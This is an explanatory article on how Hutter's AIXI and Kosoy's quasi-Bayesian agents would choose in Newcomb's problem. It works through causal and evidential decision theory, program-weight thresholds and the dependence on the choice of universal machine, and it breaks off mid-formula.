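# How AIXI and quasi-Bayesian agents behave in Newcomb's problem and its variants

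## What are Newcomb's problem, AIXI and a quasi-Bayesian agent?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about its situation. The agent picks one of two options after a reliable predictor has forecast the choice and set the payoffs based on that forecast. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Philosophers have disagreed about the right choice ever since.

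AIXI and the quasi-Bayesian agent are mathematical models of an ideal decision-maker. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed AIXI to do well in any world that a computer program can describe. It gives simpler worlds more weight and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people want), designed the quasi-Bayesian agent for worlds too complicated for the agent to describe in full. Each model has an exact rule for choosing actions, so it should be possible to calculate what each agent does in Newcomb's problem. The result depends heavily on how the rule represents the predictor.

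### The problem and the two arguments

The agent faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor, often called Omega, predicted the agent's choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to two-box. The agent knows all of this and knows that the predictor is reliable. Nozick also specified that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to choose at random, for example by tossing a coin.

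| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now will change what is in the opaque box. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whether or not the million is there. Decision theorists say that one option dominates another when, as here, it does better in every possible state of the world.

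The argument for one box starts from what the choice indicates about the forecast. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* (2019) makes the predictor 99 per cent accurate and defines the expected value of an option as the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability given that the agent chooses that option. In dollars, this gives:

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- two boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

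At 99 per cent accuracy, the expected value of one-boxing is ninety times that of two-boxing. If the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of agent, one-boxing has the higher expected value at any accuracy above 50.05 per cent. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, take this low threshold as a reason to think that problems of the same structure are fairly common. For example, employers forecast whether their staff will prove trustworthy, and someone forecasting an AI system may be able to read its source code.

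Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem even when the predictor is infallible. Some hold that the choice is then between a million dollars and a thousand, so one-boxing is plainly rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the opposing argument that an agent that takes one box is certain to find the million, but would still have been $1,000 richer had it taken both. The encyclopedia attributes the problem to a correlation between an inferior act and a good state of the world that the act does not cause. The same kind of correlation arises in a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins. Each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but each knows that the other thinks alike, so cooperating is good evidence that the other cooperates too.

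Philosophers remain divided on Newcomb's problem. In the most recent PhilPapers survey, from 2020, 39 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31 per cent towards one, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Another 31 per cent gave some other answer (respondents could endorse more than one). These figures cover 1,071 people; a further 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Decision theorists favoured two boxes more strongly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports 73 per cent of them for two boxes and 21 per cent for one, though the group numbered only 48.

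### Causal and evidential decision theory

The two arguments correspond to two general theories of choice. Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an action by the outcomes to expect given the news that the agent takes it. Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an action by what it would bring about, and holds beliefs about the already settled past fixed while it does so. Everitt and colleagues write both theories in a form that isolates the disagreement. Let $s$ be a hidden state, a fact about the world that the agent cannot observe; let $a$ be an action, $e$ an outcome and $u(e)$ the outcome's worth to the agent. Each theory picks the action that makes its own sum largest:

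$$\text{EDT:}\quad \sum_e u(e)\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a)$$

$$\text{CDT:}\quad \sum_e u(e)\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

The formulas differ only in their last factor. EDT uses $P(s\mid a)$, the probability of the hidden state given the action, while CDT uses $P(s)$, its probability regardless of the action. In Newcomb's problem the hidden state is the content of the opaque box. With the 99 per cent predictor, EDT uses a 0.99 probability of a full box for one-boxing and 0.01 for two-boxing, which reproduces the sums above. CDT uses the same probability $q$ of a full box for both actions. One-boxing is then worth $1{,}000{,}000q$ and two-boxing $1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000$, so two-boxing wins for every value of $q$.

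Everitt and colleagues give a case against the view that EDT is always more profitable than CDT. In their example, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. An agent is handed a kitten. Stroking it is pleasant and cannot cause an infection, but people who stroke kittens are more likely to have the parasite already. EDT recommends against stroking the kitten because doing so is evidence of infection. CDT recommends stroking it, and most people side with CDT here.

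A newer family of theories is meant to do better than both. An agent using functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone computes or predicts it, including in Omega's forecast, so it takes one box. An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) does the same with a whole policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions and observations. It selects the policy that would have been best to adopt before it observed anything.

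### AIXI

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles numbered from 1 to $m$. In cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment then returns an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. AIXI is designed to maximize its total reward in an unknown environment.

Its hypotheses are environment programs. An environment program $q$ runs on a fixed universal computer $U$ (a machine that can run any program), takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards as output:

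$$U(q,\;a_1 a_2 \ldots a_m) \;=\; o_1 r_1\, o_2 r_2 \ldots o_m r_m$$

A program that plays chess against the agent would read the agent's move, print a reply, read the next move and so on. The programs include every rule by which a computer could turn a stream of actions into a stream of observations and rewards, and most are nothing like a game.

In this scheme, the agent's actions are inputs to the environment program. The program does not have to account for why the agent chose them, and its credibility does not depend on how well it would have predicted them. It must print $o_k$ and $r_k$ after reading $a_1$ to $a_k$ and before reading $a_{k+1}$, so an observation can depend in any computable way on the actions so far, but not on later ones. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, put the same restriction into their definition of an environment, which takes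 a history and the current action and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward.

Infinitely many programs fit any history, so AIXI weights them using the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 as a general solution to predicting a sequence from its beginning. A program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Solomonoff's original version has no agent and only predicts sequences. In it, the weight of a sequence is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with that sequence. Short programs dominate this total, which, as *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains, is close to $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that prints it. AIXI extends the prior to programs that take actions as input.

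In cycle $k$, AIXI chooses its action by this formula:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\;\ldots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\ldots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. For one complete sequence of actions, observations and rewards, the last sum adds up the weights of all programs that output those observations and rewards when given those actions. The sequence begins with what happened in cycles 1 to $k-1$, so programs that conflict with this history drop out, and AIXI learns only in this way. The square bracket contains the total reward from the present cycle to the end. Each $\sum$ over $o$ and $r$ averages over what the environment might return at that step, and each $\max$ represents the assumption that the agent will then take the best action available to it. The $\arg\max$ at the front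 returns the action with the highest value.

The averages and maxima alternate because the agent sees $o_k$ and $r_k$ before it chooses $a_{k+1}$, so its choice can depend on them. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) compares this to minimax, the method chess programs use to look ahead through their own moves and their opponents'.

A small example shows the alternation. Suppose that only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, or 0.8 and 0.2 after scaling to sum to 1. The action "left" earns a reward of 1 under either program. The action "right" earns 0 under the shorter program and 4 under the longer one. If one cycle remains, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so AIXI goes left. If two cycles remain, AIXI goes right first. With probability 0.8 it gets nothing, learns that the shorter program is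 true, and then goes left for 1. With probability 0.2 it gets 4 and then another 4. The average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, compared with 2 for going left twice, so AIXI explores without a separate instruction to do so.

Catt and colleagues give an equivalent, more compact statement. AIXI averages all environments into a single mixture, weighted by their current credibility, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward in that mixture. After each cycle, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the latest observation and reward, then divides by the probability the mixture assigned to them. The update doesn't include the probability of the agent's own action, so only observations and rewards shift the weights.

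AIXI is a mathematical definition that no one can run. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes it as only limit-computable, which means a computer can generate a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but nothing signals when it has settled. AIXI's appeal as an ideal comes from an optimality result. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI maximises expected total reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, and so sets the upper bound on Shane Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, which is defined as that average. The result covers only computable environments that receive actions and return observations.

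### Quasi-Bayesian agents

A Bayesian agent spreads its belief over a collection of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything that might happen, and shifts belief towards those that predict well. AIXI is a Bayesian agent with a very large collection. Catt and colleagues prove that if the true environment is in the collection, the agent's forecasts converge on the true probabilities along the course of events that its policy produces. If the true environment is not in the collection, the proof doesn't apply, and no comparable guarantee holds in general.

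Kosoy thinks that the second situation is the normal one. In an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, she argues that the real world is much more complex than any model an agent could hold. She particularly stresses agents that have to reason about themselves. Such an agent must be able to do calculations with all of its hypotheses, so it is more complex than any of them, and none of them can fully describe it. There is also an older paradox, in which an agent that is told what it will do may do the opposite. Predictors make the problem worse, in her view, because an agent that faces an accurate predictor of itself cannot also have an accurate model of the predictor. She therefore treats Newcomb's problem as a special case of a world too complex to model.

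Kosoy's remedy is to let a hypothesis leave some things unspecified. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern that a computer could find. A Bayesian hypothesis can't describe only the even bits, because it is a probability distribution over the whole string and so assigns probabilities to the odd bits too. Kosoy's hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which the even bits are 0, whatever the odd bits do. Filan objects that a Bayesian could average over all the distributions in the set and carry on as before. Kosoy replies that the average would itself be a single distribution, with definite predictions about the odd bits, and that the agent would be falsely certain that the whole world is simple enough for it to compute.

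When a hypothesis is a set, it gives each action a range of expected rewards, and a quasi-Bayesian agent judges the action by the lowest one. Kosoy's simplest example of a set is an interval, such as a probability between 0.3 and 0.45. If a coin's chance of landing heads is in this interval, a ticket that pays 1 on heads has a worst-case value of 0.3. A ticket that pays 1 on tails has a worst-case value of 0.55, because tails is least likely when heads has a chance of 0.45. The two values add up to 0.85, although a person who holds both tickets is sure to receive 1. The missing 0.15 is the width of the interval, which is how much the hypothesis leaves open about the chance of heads. If the hypothesis gave heads a single probability, the two values would add up to 1.

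An agent that acts over time applies the same rule to environments and policies. Its hypotheses are sets $H_1, H_2, \ldots$ of environments, and each set has a prior weight $w_i$. If $V(\pi,\mu)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, the agent looks for the policy that makes this sum largest:

$$\sum_i w_i \,\min_{\mu\in H_i} V(\pi,\mu)$$

The minimum is taken only over the environments that one hypothesis allows, not over everything that could conceivably go wrong. A hypothesis with a single environment leaves no room for pessimism, and if every hypothesis is like that, the formula reduces to ordinary Bayesian expected reward. The minimum is meant to guarantee that whenever a hypothesis is true, meaning that the real environment lies in its set, the agent will learn this and do at least as well as the hypothesis permits it to count on, whatever the unmodelled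 part of the world does. In the example of the bits, the agent should earn everything that knowledge of the even bits makes available.

Kosoy first called such agents "quasi-Bayesian". She and Alex Appel later developed the idea at length and renamed it "infra-Bayesian", the word most of the later literature uses. Kosoy says she took the sets of probabilities from imprecise probability, a field that already had uses in mathematical economics, and applied them to agents that learn from reward. An agent that learns from an observation in the obvious way, by updating each distribution in the set separately, can abandon a plan that it was right to make. It can avoid this by choosing its whole policy at the start and keeping to it. Kosoy and Appel also introduced more general objects than sets, for which a consistent method of updating exists.

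### What a predictor responds to

Newcomb's predictor fits badly into either formula because it responds to the agent's policy. It fills the opaque box before the agent acts, based on what the agent would do if presented with the boxes. AIXI's environment programs receive the agent's actions as input, but not the policy behind them. In such a program for Newcomb's problem, the step that fills the box has to run before the agent's choice arrives, and the rule "insert the million if the agent would take one box" requires information that the program never receives.

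Everitt and colleagues describe models like AIXI's as dualistic, because the agent is outside its environment, which has no information about the agent except its actions. This is accurate for chess. They point out that in Newcomb's problem it is unclear which probabilities a dualistic rule should assign to each outcome under each action. The rule takes one box if given EDT's probabilities and two if given CDT's.

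Replacing single environments with sets does not remove the difficulty. A quasi-Bayesian hypothesis can include one environment in which the opaque box is full and another in which it is empty, but nothing in such a set ties the box's content to the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel add this connection with the Nirvana trick, which gives unlimited reward to any branch of events in which the forecast proves false.

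## Does AIXI take one box or two when it meets the problem once?

Under Hutter's formula, the answer depends on how AIXI's weight is distributed over programs. AIXI takes one box if more than a thousandth of its total weight is on programs in which the opaque box's payout depends on the action, and both boxes if less than that is. Readers of the formula have argued informally for each answer, and they disagree mostly about how long such programs have to be.

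"Once" refers to the number of times AIXI plays Newcomb's problem. The problem stipulates that the agent knows the rules and has good reason to trust the predictor, so a fair test gives AIXI the same background. AIXI needs a long history from which it has learned how the physical world behaves, how explanations in English relate to that world, and how well Omega forecasts. With no history, AIXI would have no information about boxes, money or predictors, and its choice between two meaningless signals would depend only on the prior. Some people conclude that AIXI, as a learning system, can do no better than a coin toss on any problem it meets a single time, but this doesn't follow when AIXI has already learned the relevant background.

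Suppose Omega prepares AIXI's two boxes, closes them and leaves them in plain view. AIXI then watches Omega play with 1,000 other agents. In each game, AIXI sees Omega fill the opaque box or leave it empty before the agent arrives. It then sees the agent hear the rules, choose and find out what it got. Some agents take one box and some take both, and Omega predicts every choice correctly. Nobody touches AIXI's boxes during these games. AIXI then makes its own choice. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that this is AIXI's last cycle and that each dollar is worth one unit of reward.

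### Full, empty and linked programs

Programs that fit AIXI's history can still make different predictions about the opaque box. They fall into three classes, with total weights $f$, $e$ and $c$, scaled so that $f+e+c=1$.

| Class | Weight | Reward for one box | Reward for both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: the opaque box already holds the million | $f$ | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Empty: the opaque box already holds nothing | $e$ | 0 | 1,000 |
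| Linked: the action input sets the contents | $c$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Hutter's definition allows linked programs even though Omega fills the box before the agent acts. A program that simulated events in the order in which they happen would have to fill the box first, but the definition only requires a program to print each observation and reward before it reads the next action. Since the box is opaque, nothing the program has to print before the choice depends on the contents. It can leave the contents undetermined until it reads the action, then print the matching reward. If the box were transparent, no linked program could do this, because it would have to print what the agent sees inside before it read the action.

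The formula also doesn't depend on how a program works internally. One linked program might leave a blank and fill it in when the action arrives. Another might simulate both forecasts from the moment Omega prepares the box, then delete the branch that conflicts with the action. A third might start from axioms that describe the physical world outside AIXI, add AIXI's actions as further axioms, and search for a proof that AIXI's next input bit is 0 or that it is 1. These programs give the same rewards for the same actions, so they all count towards $c$, each with a weight that depends on its length.

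### The 0.1 per cent threshold

AIXI runs every surviving program with each action and averages the rewards:

$$V(\text{one}) = 1{,}000{,}000f + 0e + 1{,}000{,}000c = 1{,}000{,}000(f+c)$$

$$V(\text{two}) = 1{,}001{,}000f + 1{,}000e + 1{,}000c = 1{,}000{,}000f + 1{,}000(f+e+c)$$

The three weights sum to 1, so the last term is just 1,000. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$V(\text{one}) - V(\text{two}) = 1{,}000{,}000c - 1{,}000$$

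AIXI therefore takes one box exactly when $c$ is greater than 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1 per cent.

The relative weight of full and empty programs doesn't affect AIXI's choice, because taking both boxes earns $1,000 more under either kind. Under a linked program, taking one box earns $999,000 more, so a small weight on linked programs is enough to make AIXI take one box. Suppose AIXI gives 99.8 per cent of its weight to empty programs and 0.2 per cent to linked ones. Taking one box is then worth $2,000 on average and taking both is worth $1,000, so AIXI takes one box even though it is almost certain that it will find nothing inside.

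If Omega sometimes makes mistakes, AIXI needs a fourth class of programs. AIXI's programs are deterministic, so it represents a mistaken forecast with reversed programs, which leave the box empty if the agent takes one box and fill it if the agent takes both. If these have weight $d$, the same subtraction gives $1{,}000{,}000(c-d) - 1{,}000$, and AIXI takes one box when $c-d$ is greater than 0.1 per cent. If the link is right 99 per cent of the time, $c$ and $d$ must total more than about 0.102 per cent. If they total 100 per cent, the link must be right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, which is also the threshold for one-boxing under EDT.

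Reversed programs are also why AIXI has to learn about Omega first. If AIXI has never seen a forecast, a rule that matches the contents to the action is about as simple as a rule that does the opposite, so their effects nearly cancel and AIXI takes both boxes. After 1,000 correct forecasts, a linked program can reuse the rule that governs the other games, while a reversed program is longer because it needs an exception to that rule.

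### Actions as inputs or as outputs

These sums depend on AIXI running each program twice, once with each action. Some people who expect AIXI to take one box have disputed this. They hold that the programs take no input and that each one generates a complete history, including the agent's own actions. AIXI would then evaluate an action by keeping only the programs that generate it. This reading has some basis, since the programs in Solomonoff's original theory of prediction take no input.

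It would also change the answer. Suppose the programs that generate "one box, full" and "two boxes, empty" have 49.5 per cent of the weight each, and those that generate "one box, empty" and "two boxes, full" have 0.5 per cent each. Keeping only the programs that generate a given action then gives the same expected payoffs as EDT with a 99 per cent predictor, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. AIXI would then take one box, even without any linked programs.

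Hutter's definition rules this reading out, because its programs receive the actions as input and print only observations and rewards. A program's weight depends only on its length, so one that has already filled the box keeps its full weight whichever action AIXI considers. With the numbers above, a full box and an empty box each get half of the weight under either action, so taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. This doesn't settle whether AIXI is a causal decision-maker in general, but it does mean that an argument for one-boxing has to rely on linked programs or an equivalent.

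### The ten-bit threshold

Under the Solomonoff prior, a weight is a statement about length. Take the simplest case, in which one full or empty program of $\ell$ bits competes with one linked program of $\ell+K$ bits, and both fit the history perfectly. Then

$$c = \frac{2^{-(\ell+K)}}{2^{-\ell}+2^{-(\ell+K)}} = \frac{1}{2^K+1}$$

AIXI takes one box when this is greater than 1/1,000:

$$\frac{1}{2^K+1} > \frac{1}{1{,}000} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 2^K < 999 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad K < \log_2 999 \approx 9.96$$

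AIXI takes one box if the linked program is at most nine bits longer than its rival. The break-even point is just under ten bits, and programs have a whole number of bits. At nine bits, $c$ is 1/513 and the expected payoff is $949 higher for one box than for two. At ten bits, $c$ is 1/1,025 and it is $24 lower. If the linked program has two rivals of equal length, one with a full box and one with an empty box, the limit falls to eight bits.

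The threshold depends on the ratio of the prizes. If the opaque box may hold $M$ and the clear box holds $t$, AIXI takes one box when $c$ is greater than $t/M$, which means $2^K < M/t - 1$ when there is a single rival. With the large prize kept at $1,000,000, this gives:

| Money in the clear box | Weight that linked programs need | Longest linked program that wins |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.0001% | 19 bits longer than its rival |
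| $1,000 | 0.1% | 9 bits longer |
| $100,000 | 10% | 3 bits longer |
| $500,000 | 50% | at least 1 bit shorter |

The dominance argument recommends taking both boxes whatever this ratio is, whether the extra prize is one dollar or half a million. AIXI's choice depends on the ratio, because linked programs never lose all their weight. As long as they outweigh the reversed programs, AIXI takes one box whenever the ratio of prizes is above some threshold.

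Ten bits is very little code. One character of ordinary text takes eight bits, so an uncompressed 20-character condition takes 160. Code on a well-chosen universal machine can be much more compact, but a linked program still has room for only about one character's worth of extra instructions.

### Why AIXI might take both boxes

AIXI has a long record of a world in which objects stay where people put them and the contents of closed boxes don't change when someone nearby makes a decision. People who expect it to take both boxes argue that the shortest programs for such a record will resemble physics, with a compact set of laws and a starting state from which they calculate what follows. In such a program, Omega is a physical object that examines agents, predicts their choices and puts money in boxes. The same laws that produce the other 1,000 games fill AIXI's opaque box or leave it empty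 well before the program receives AIXI's action. AIXI prefers to take both boxes in either case.

The 1,000 games support this, even though they also show how accurate Omega's forecasts are. If the agents' choices are unpredictable, a program needs up to 1,000 bits to list them, and another 1,000 if it lists Omega's forecasts separately. A program can avoid the second 1,000 bits by deriving each choice and its forecast from the same source, such as the agent's source code. A program that is 1,000 bits shorter gets $2^{1{,}000}$ times the weight, so AIXI will be practically certain that Omega's forecasts of the other agents share a source with those agents' choices.

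The program receives AIXI's action as input, so nothing inside the program produces it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, contrasts Emmy, an imagined agent made of the same pieces as her environment, with Alexei, an imagined agent whom AIXI models well. A program can describe how a predictor inspects Emmy's pieces and calculates what they will do. For an agent like Alexei, the program contains no pieces that produce the choice, so Omega can't predict it by this usual method.

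A linked program therefore has to treat AIXI as a special case, specifying that Omega's forecast in this game comes from the action input for this cycle, not from an inspection or another cycle's input, and that nothing else in the world responds to that input early. These instructions add bits to the program without helping to explain anything AIXI has seen. On this view, the more AIXI learns about ordinary physics, the more strongly it favors taking both boxes.

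AIXI can behave this way even if every belief it acts on is correct, including its belief that Omega forecasts well. It may conclude that an accurate predictor would expect it to take both boxes, put nearly all its weight on programs in which the box is empty, then take both boxes and collect $1,000. (How a predictor could forecast an uncomputable agent is a separate problem.) But AIXI cannot represent a world in which its formula is the source of both the forecast and the action. Those who argue for two boxes consider the linked program a poor substitute, because it gets the payoffs right by falsely treating the choice as a cause of what was already in the box.

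### Why AIXI might take one box

The opposing argument is that if AIXI is truly convinced that Omega is accurate, it must give substantial weight to programs in which the forecast is right whichever action it takes. If it doesn't, it hasn't yet seen enough evidence, and it isn't facing Newcomb's problem as Nozick described it. Omega has made a mistake if an agent takes both boxes in a full program and gets $1,001,000, or takes one box in an empty program and gets nothing. An agent that puts all its weight on these two classes of program therefore expects Omega to be wrong for one of its two possible actions.

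However, "Omega is accurate" could mean that the forecast will match the action the agent actually takes, or that it would have matched either action. The argument needs the second, stronger claim. The 1,000 games are evidence for the first, but each agent chose only once, so AIXI never saw what the box would have held if the same agent had chosen differently. An AIXI agent that is sure of the first claim and gives no weight to the second can expect an empty box and take both boxes without contradiction.

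Defenders of one-boxing also deny that a linked program involves magic. In a deterministic world, if someone goes to the shop today, the state of the world long ago already ensured it. A world with the same laws in which that person stays at home must have started differently. A predictor who reads the starting state will be right in both worlds, and neither involves an influence on the past. AIXI makes a similar comparison by running the program once with "one box" as input and once with "two boxes". A linked program treats this difference as part of the starting state, where Omega can read it.

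This is a good reply to the charge of magic, but the link still makes the program longer. A fact in the starting state would normally leave traces that AIXI could observe before it acts, and Hutter's definition excludes any program in which earlier observations depend on a later action. The linked program must therefore make the fact available to Omega while hiding it from AIXI. Defenders answer that the problem itself hides the fact, since the box is opaque. That explains why AIXI cannot see the contents, but not why only Omega has access to the action.

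One suggestion is that the link adds fewer than a hundred bits, and that AIXI with a camera receives hundreds of bits of new information in a fraction of a second. The extra length is constant, so a constant amount of evidence should be enough to overcome it.

If the linked program is 100 bits longer than its unlinked counterpart, $c$ is about $8\times10^{-31}$, and AIXI takes one box only if the large prize is at least about $10^{30}$ times the small one. Evidence can make up for the extra length only if the longer program predicts it better. Before AIXI makes its own choice, the two programs print the same observations, so each new observation either eliminates both or leaves both weights unchanged. A million more games between Omega and other agents would leave the ratio between the programs' weights at $2^{K}$ to 1. AIXI gets evidence that distinguishes the programs only when it opens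 its own box, which is too late for a single play but matters a great deal when the problem is repeated.

A history can also affect the result by changing which programs are short. Suppose AIXI has learned nothing about how Omega works, and the shortest description of all the games is the rule "the box holds the million if the player takes one box". A program with this rule looks up the player's choice, which in AIXI's game is determined by the input, so the rule needs no exception for AIXI. A program that fixes the contents of AIXI's box needs at least one extra bit to specify whether the box is full, and more to make an exception to the rule. $K$ may then be negative, and AIXI takes one box. If AIXI has instead watched Omega scan each agent's code and run it, the physical account is the general rule, and linking the box to AIXI's action requires an exception. The two sides may therefore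 both be right, but about different histories.

### Programs that stop on a false forecast

A program can also connect the forecast with the action by fixing the contents of the box early, as a physical account would, and comparing the forecast with the action when the action arrives. The program continues if they match and otherwise loops forever, printing nothing more. Such a program satisfies both parts of the problem, because Omega has filled the box before the choice and no completed run contains a false forecast.

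Let $u$ be the weight of the programs of this kind that forecast one box, and $v$ the weight of those that forecast two. AIXI adds up only the programs that print a complete sequence of observations and rewards, so a program that has stopped contributes nothing. In effect, AIXI counts the missing probability as zero reward. If it has only stopping programs to consider, the values are

$$V(\text{one}) = 1{,}000{,}000u + 0v \qquad\qquad V(\text{two}) = 0u + 1{,}000v$$

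and AIXI takes one box when $u$ is greater than $v/1{,}000$. With 1 per cent of the weight on "forecast one" and 99 per cent on "forecast two", one box is worth $10,000 and both boxes are worth $990. AIXI takes one box, although in 99 per cent of its weighted hypotheses the world ends when it does so.

If stopping programs are included alongside the other classes and all the weights sum to 1, AIXI takes one box when $c + 1.001u > 0.001$. Programs that forecast one box and stop on a mismatch count toward one-boxing almost exactly as much as linked programs of the same weight. Stopping programs that forecast two boxes affect the sum just as ordinary empty programs do, because they contribute nothing if AIXI takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both.

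This result depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Suppose that AIXI receives an extra million for taking part, whatever it chooses. With full, empty and linked programs, the bonus adds the same amount to both actions and changes nothing. With stopping programs, AIXI loses the bonus whenever the program stops, so the comparison becomes

$$2{,}000{,}000u > 1{,}001{,}000v$$

Now $u$ has to be more than half of $v$, and the agent with 1 per cent on "forecast one" takes both boxes. Rewards in later cycles have the same effect, because a program that stops gives none of them. The larger these later rewards, the closer the threshold comes to $u > v$, where AIXI makes whichever choice it thinks Omega most probably forecast. An unconditional bonus is a poor reason to choose differently in Newcomb's problem. One-boxing on these grounds results more from how AIXI accounts for programs that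 stop than from any understanding of the predictor.

AIXI would take one box if it rescaled the surviving weights to sum to 1 separately for each action, but Hutter's formula does not include this step. With the rescaling, one box would be worth $1,000,000 and both boxes $1,000, for any positive values of $u$ and $v$. An agent would get the same values from programs that generate its actions, the reading that Hutter's definition excludes.

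Stopping programs face the same objection about length as linked ones. Removing the comparison and the loop leaves a shorter program that fits the history equally well. If the ordinary full and empty programs are equally long, AIXI takes one box only if the stopping versions are at most eight bits longer. The limit is tighter if AIXI already expects that Omega has forecast two boxes, because full programs then have little weight and the stopping programs built from them have even less. A linked program doesn't have this disadvantage, since it contains no forecast until the action arrives.

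### The choice of universal machine

All of these lengths depend on the universal computer $U$ that runs the programs, and Hutter's definition allows any universal computer. Switching to another changes the length of the shortest program for a given task by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two machines. This hardly matters for prediction over a long period, because evidence eventually outweighs any fixed number of bits. It matters in a single Newcomb's problem because the threshold is only ten bits and no evidence separates the programs before AIXI chooses.

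In most programming languages, a program calculates each value when it reaches the instruction to do so. In a language with lazy evaluation, it calculates a value only when something else needs it. Without any special instructions, a lazy program can define the contents of the box in terms of the player's action and leave them uncalculated until the player opens it. In an ordinary language, the programmer would have to write the delay by hand. The same description of the same games could therefore yield a short linked program on one machine and a much longer one on the other, and AIXI could take one box on the first and both on the second. A designer could even give either kind of program a one-bit abbreviation, and the machine would still be universal.

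Choosing a standard language with no features that favour one answer excludes deliberately rigged machines, but it doesn't settle which answer AIXI gives. A gap of ten bits can come from ordinary details, such as how briefly a language lets a program refer to its next input. No one can measure the gap by experiment, since AIXI is uncomputable, and no one has calculated $c$ for a realistic history on any particular machine.

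Knowing the value of $c$ would not resolve a further disagreement about what Newcomb's problem requires. The problem stipulates that the agent knows Omega has already filled the box or left it empty, and it is unclear whether an AIXI agent that relies on linked programs knows this. Those programs correctly predict every observation, including the sight of Omega closing the box and walking away, but they assign no contents to the box until they receive the action. If knowing the setup requires a hypothesis in which the contents are already settled, AIXI meets the problem's conditions only when linked programs have negligible weight, and it then takes both boxes unless stopping programs change the result. If predicting everything the agent can observe is enough, AIXI can meet the conditions with any value of $c$, and the formula allows either choice.

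## Is AIXI a causal or an evidential decision-maker?

AIXI has the form of a causal decision-maker, because considering an action never changes the weight it gives any program. It can still make the choices that EDT recommends, because in some of its programs the action determines what the opaque box held. Some people who know Hutter's formula well have taken AIXI to implement CDT. Others have replied that it can behave like almost any decision theory, depending on its history.

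CDT and EDT in their usual forms cover a single choice, while AIXI makes many. Everitt and colleagues extended both theories to agents that act repeatedly, so the theories can be compared directly with AIXI. They found two natural ways to extend EDT but only one to extend CDT.

### An agent inside its world

In their model, the agent is part of the world it acts in. The hidden state $s$ now includes facts about the agent itself, such as whether it carries a parasite, and it can influence both what the agent does and what the world returns. In each cycle $i$ the agent takes an action $a_i$ and receives a percept $e_i$, which is the observation and reward together. Let $h_i$ be the history before cycle $i$. The agent's model of the world, $\mu$, is a product of three kinds of factor:

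$$\mu(s,\,a_1e_1\ldots a_me_m)=\mu(s)\prod_{i=1}^{m}\mu(a_i\mid s,h_i)\,\mu(e_i\mid s,h_i,a_i)$$

The first factor is the probability of the hidden state. The factor $\mu(a_i\mid s,h_i)$ is the agent's forecast of how likely it would be to take this action if $s$ were the hidden state. The last factor describes how the world responds. AIXI's programs have no counterpart to the agent's forecast of its own action.

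The model must give every action a probability above zero, even actions the agent will never take. Otherwise EDT would sometimes have to condition on an event of probability zero, which is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, find this kind of repair unsatisfactory. They imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions and takes the better one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Taking the better action is then evidence that the agent has a fault, so EDT may reject that action.

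Everitt and colleagues also give the agent a fixed last cycle $m$. An agent that always looks the same number of cycles ahead may later abandon its plan. With a fixed last cycle, each of their rules can select a time-consistent policy, one the agent will still choose to follow at every later point.

### Two evidential rules and one causal rule

All the rules value a policy by working forward one cycle at a time. Let $h$ be the history so far, $a$ the action under consideration and $\pi$ the policy that the agent follows afterwards. The value is

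$$V^\pi(h,a)=\sum_e p(e)\,\big[u(e)+V^\pi(hae)\big]$$

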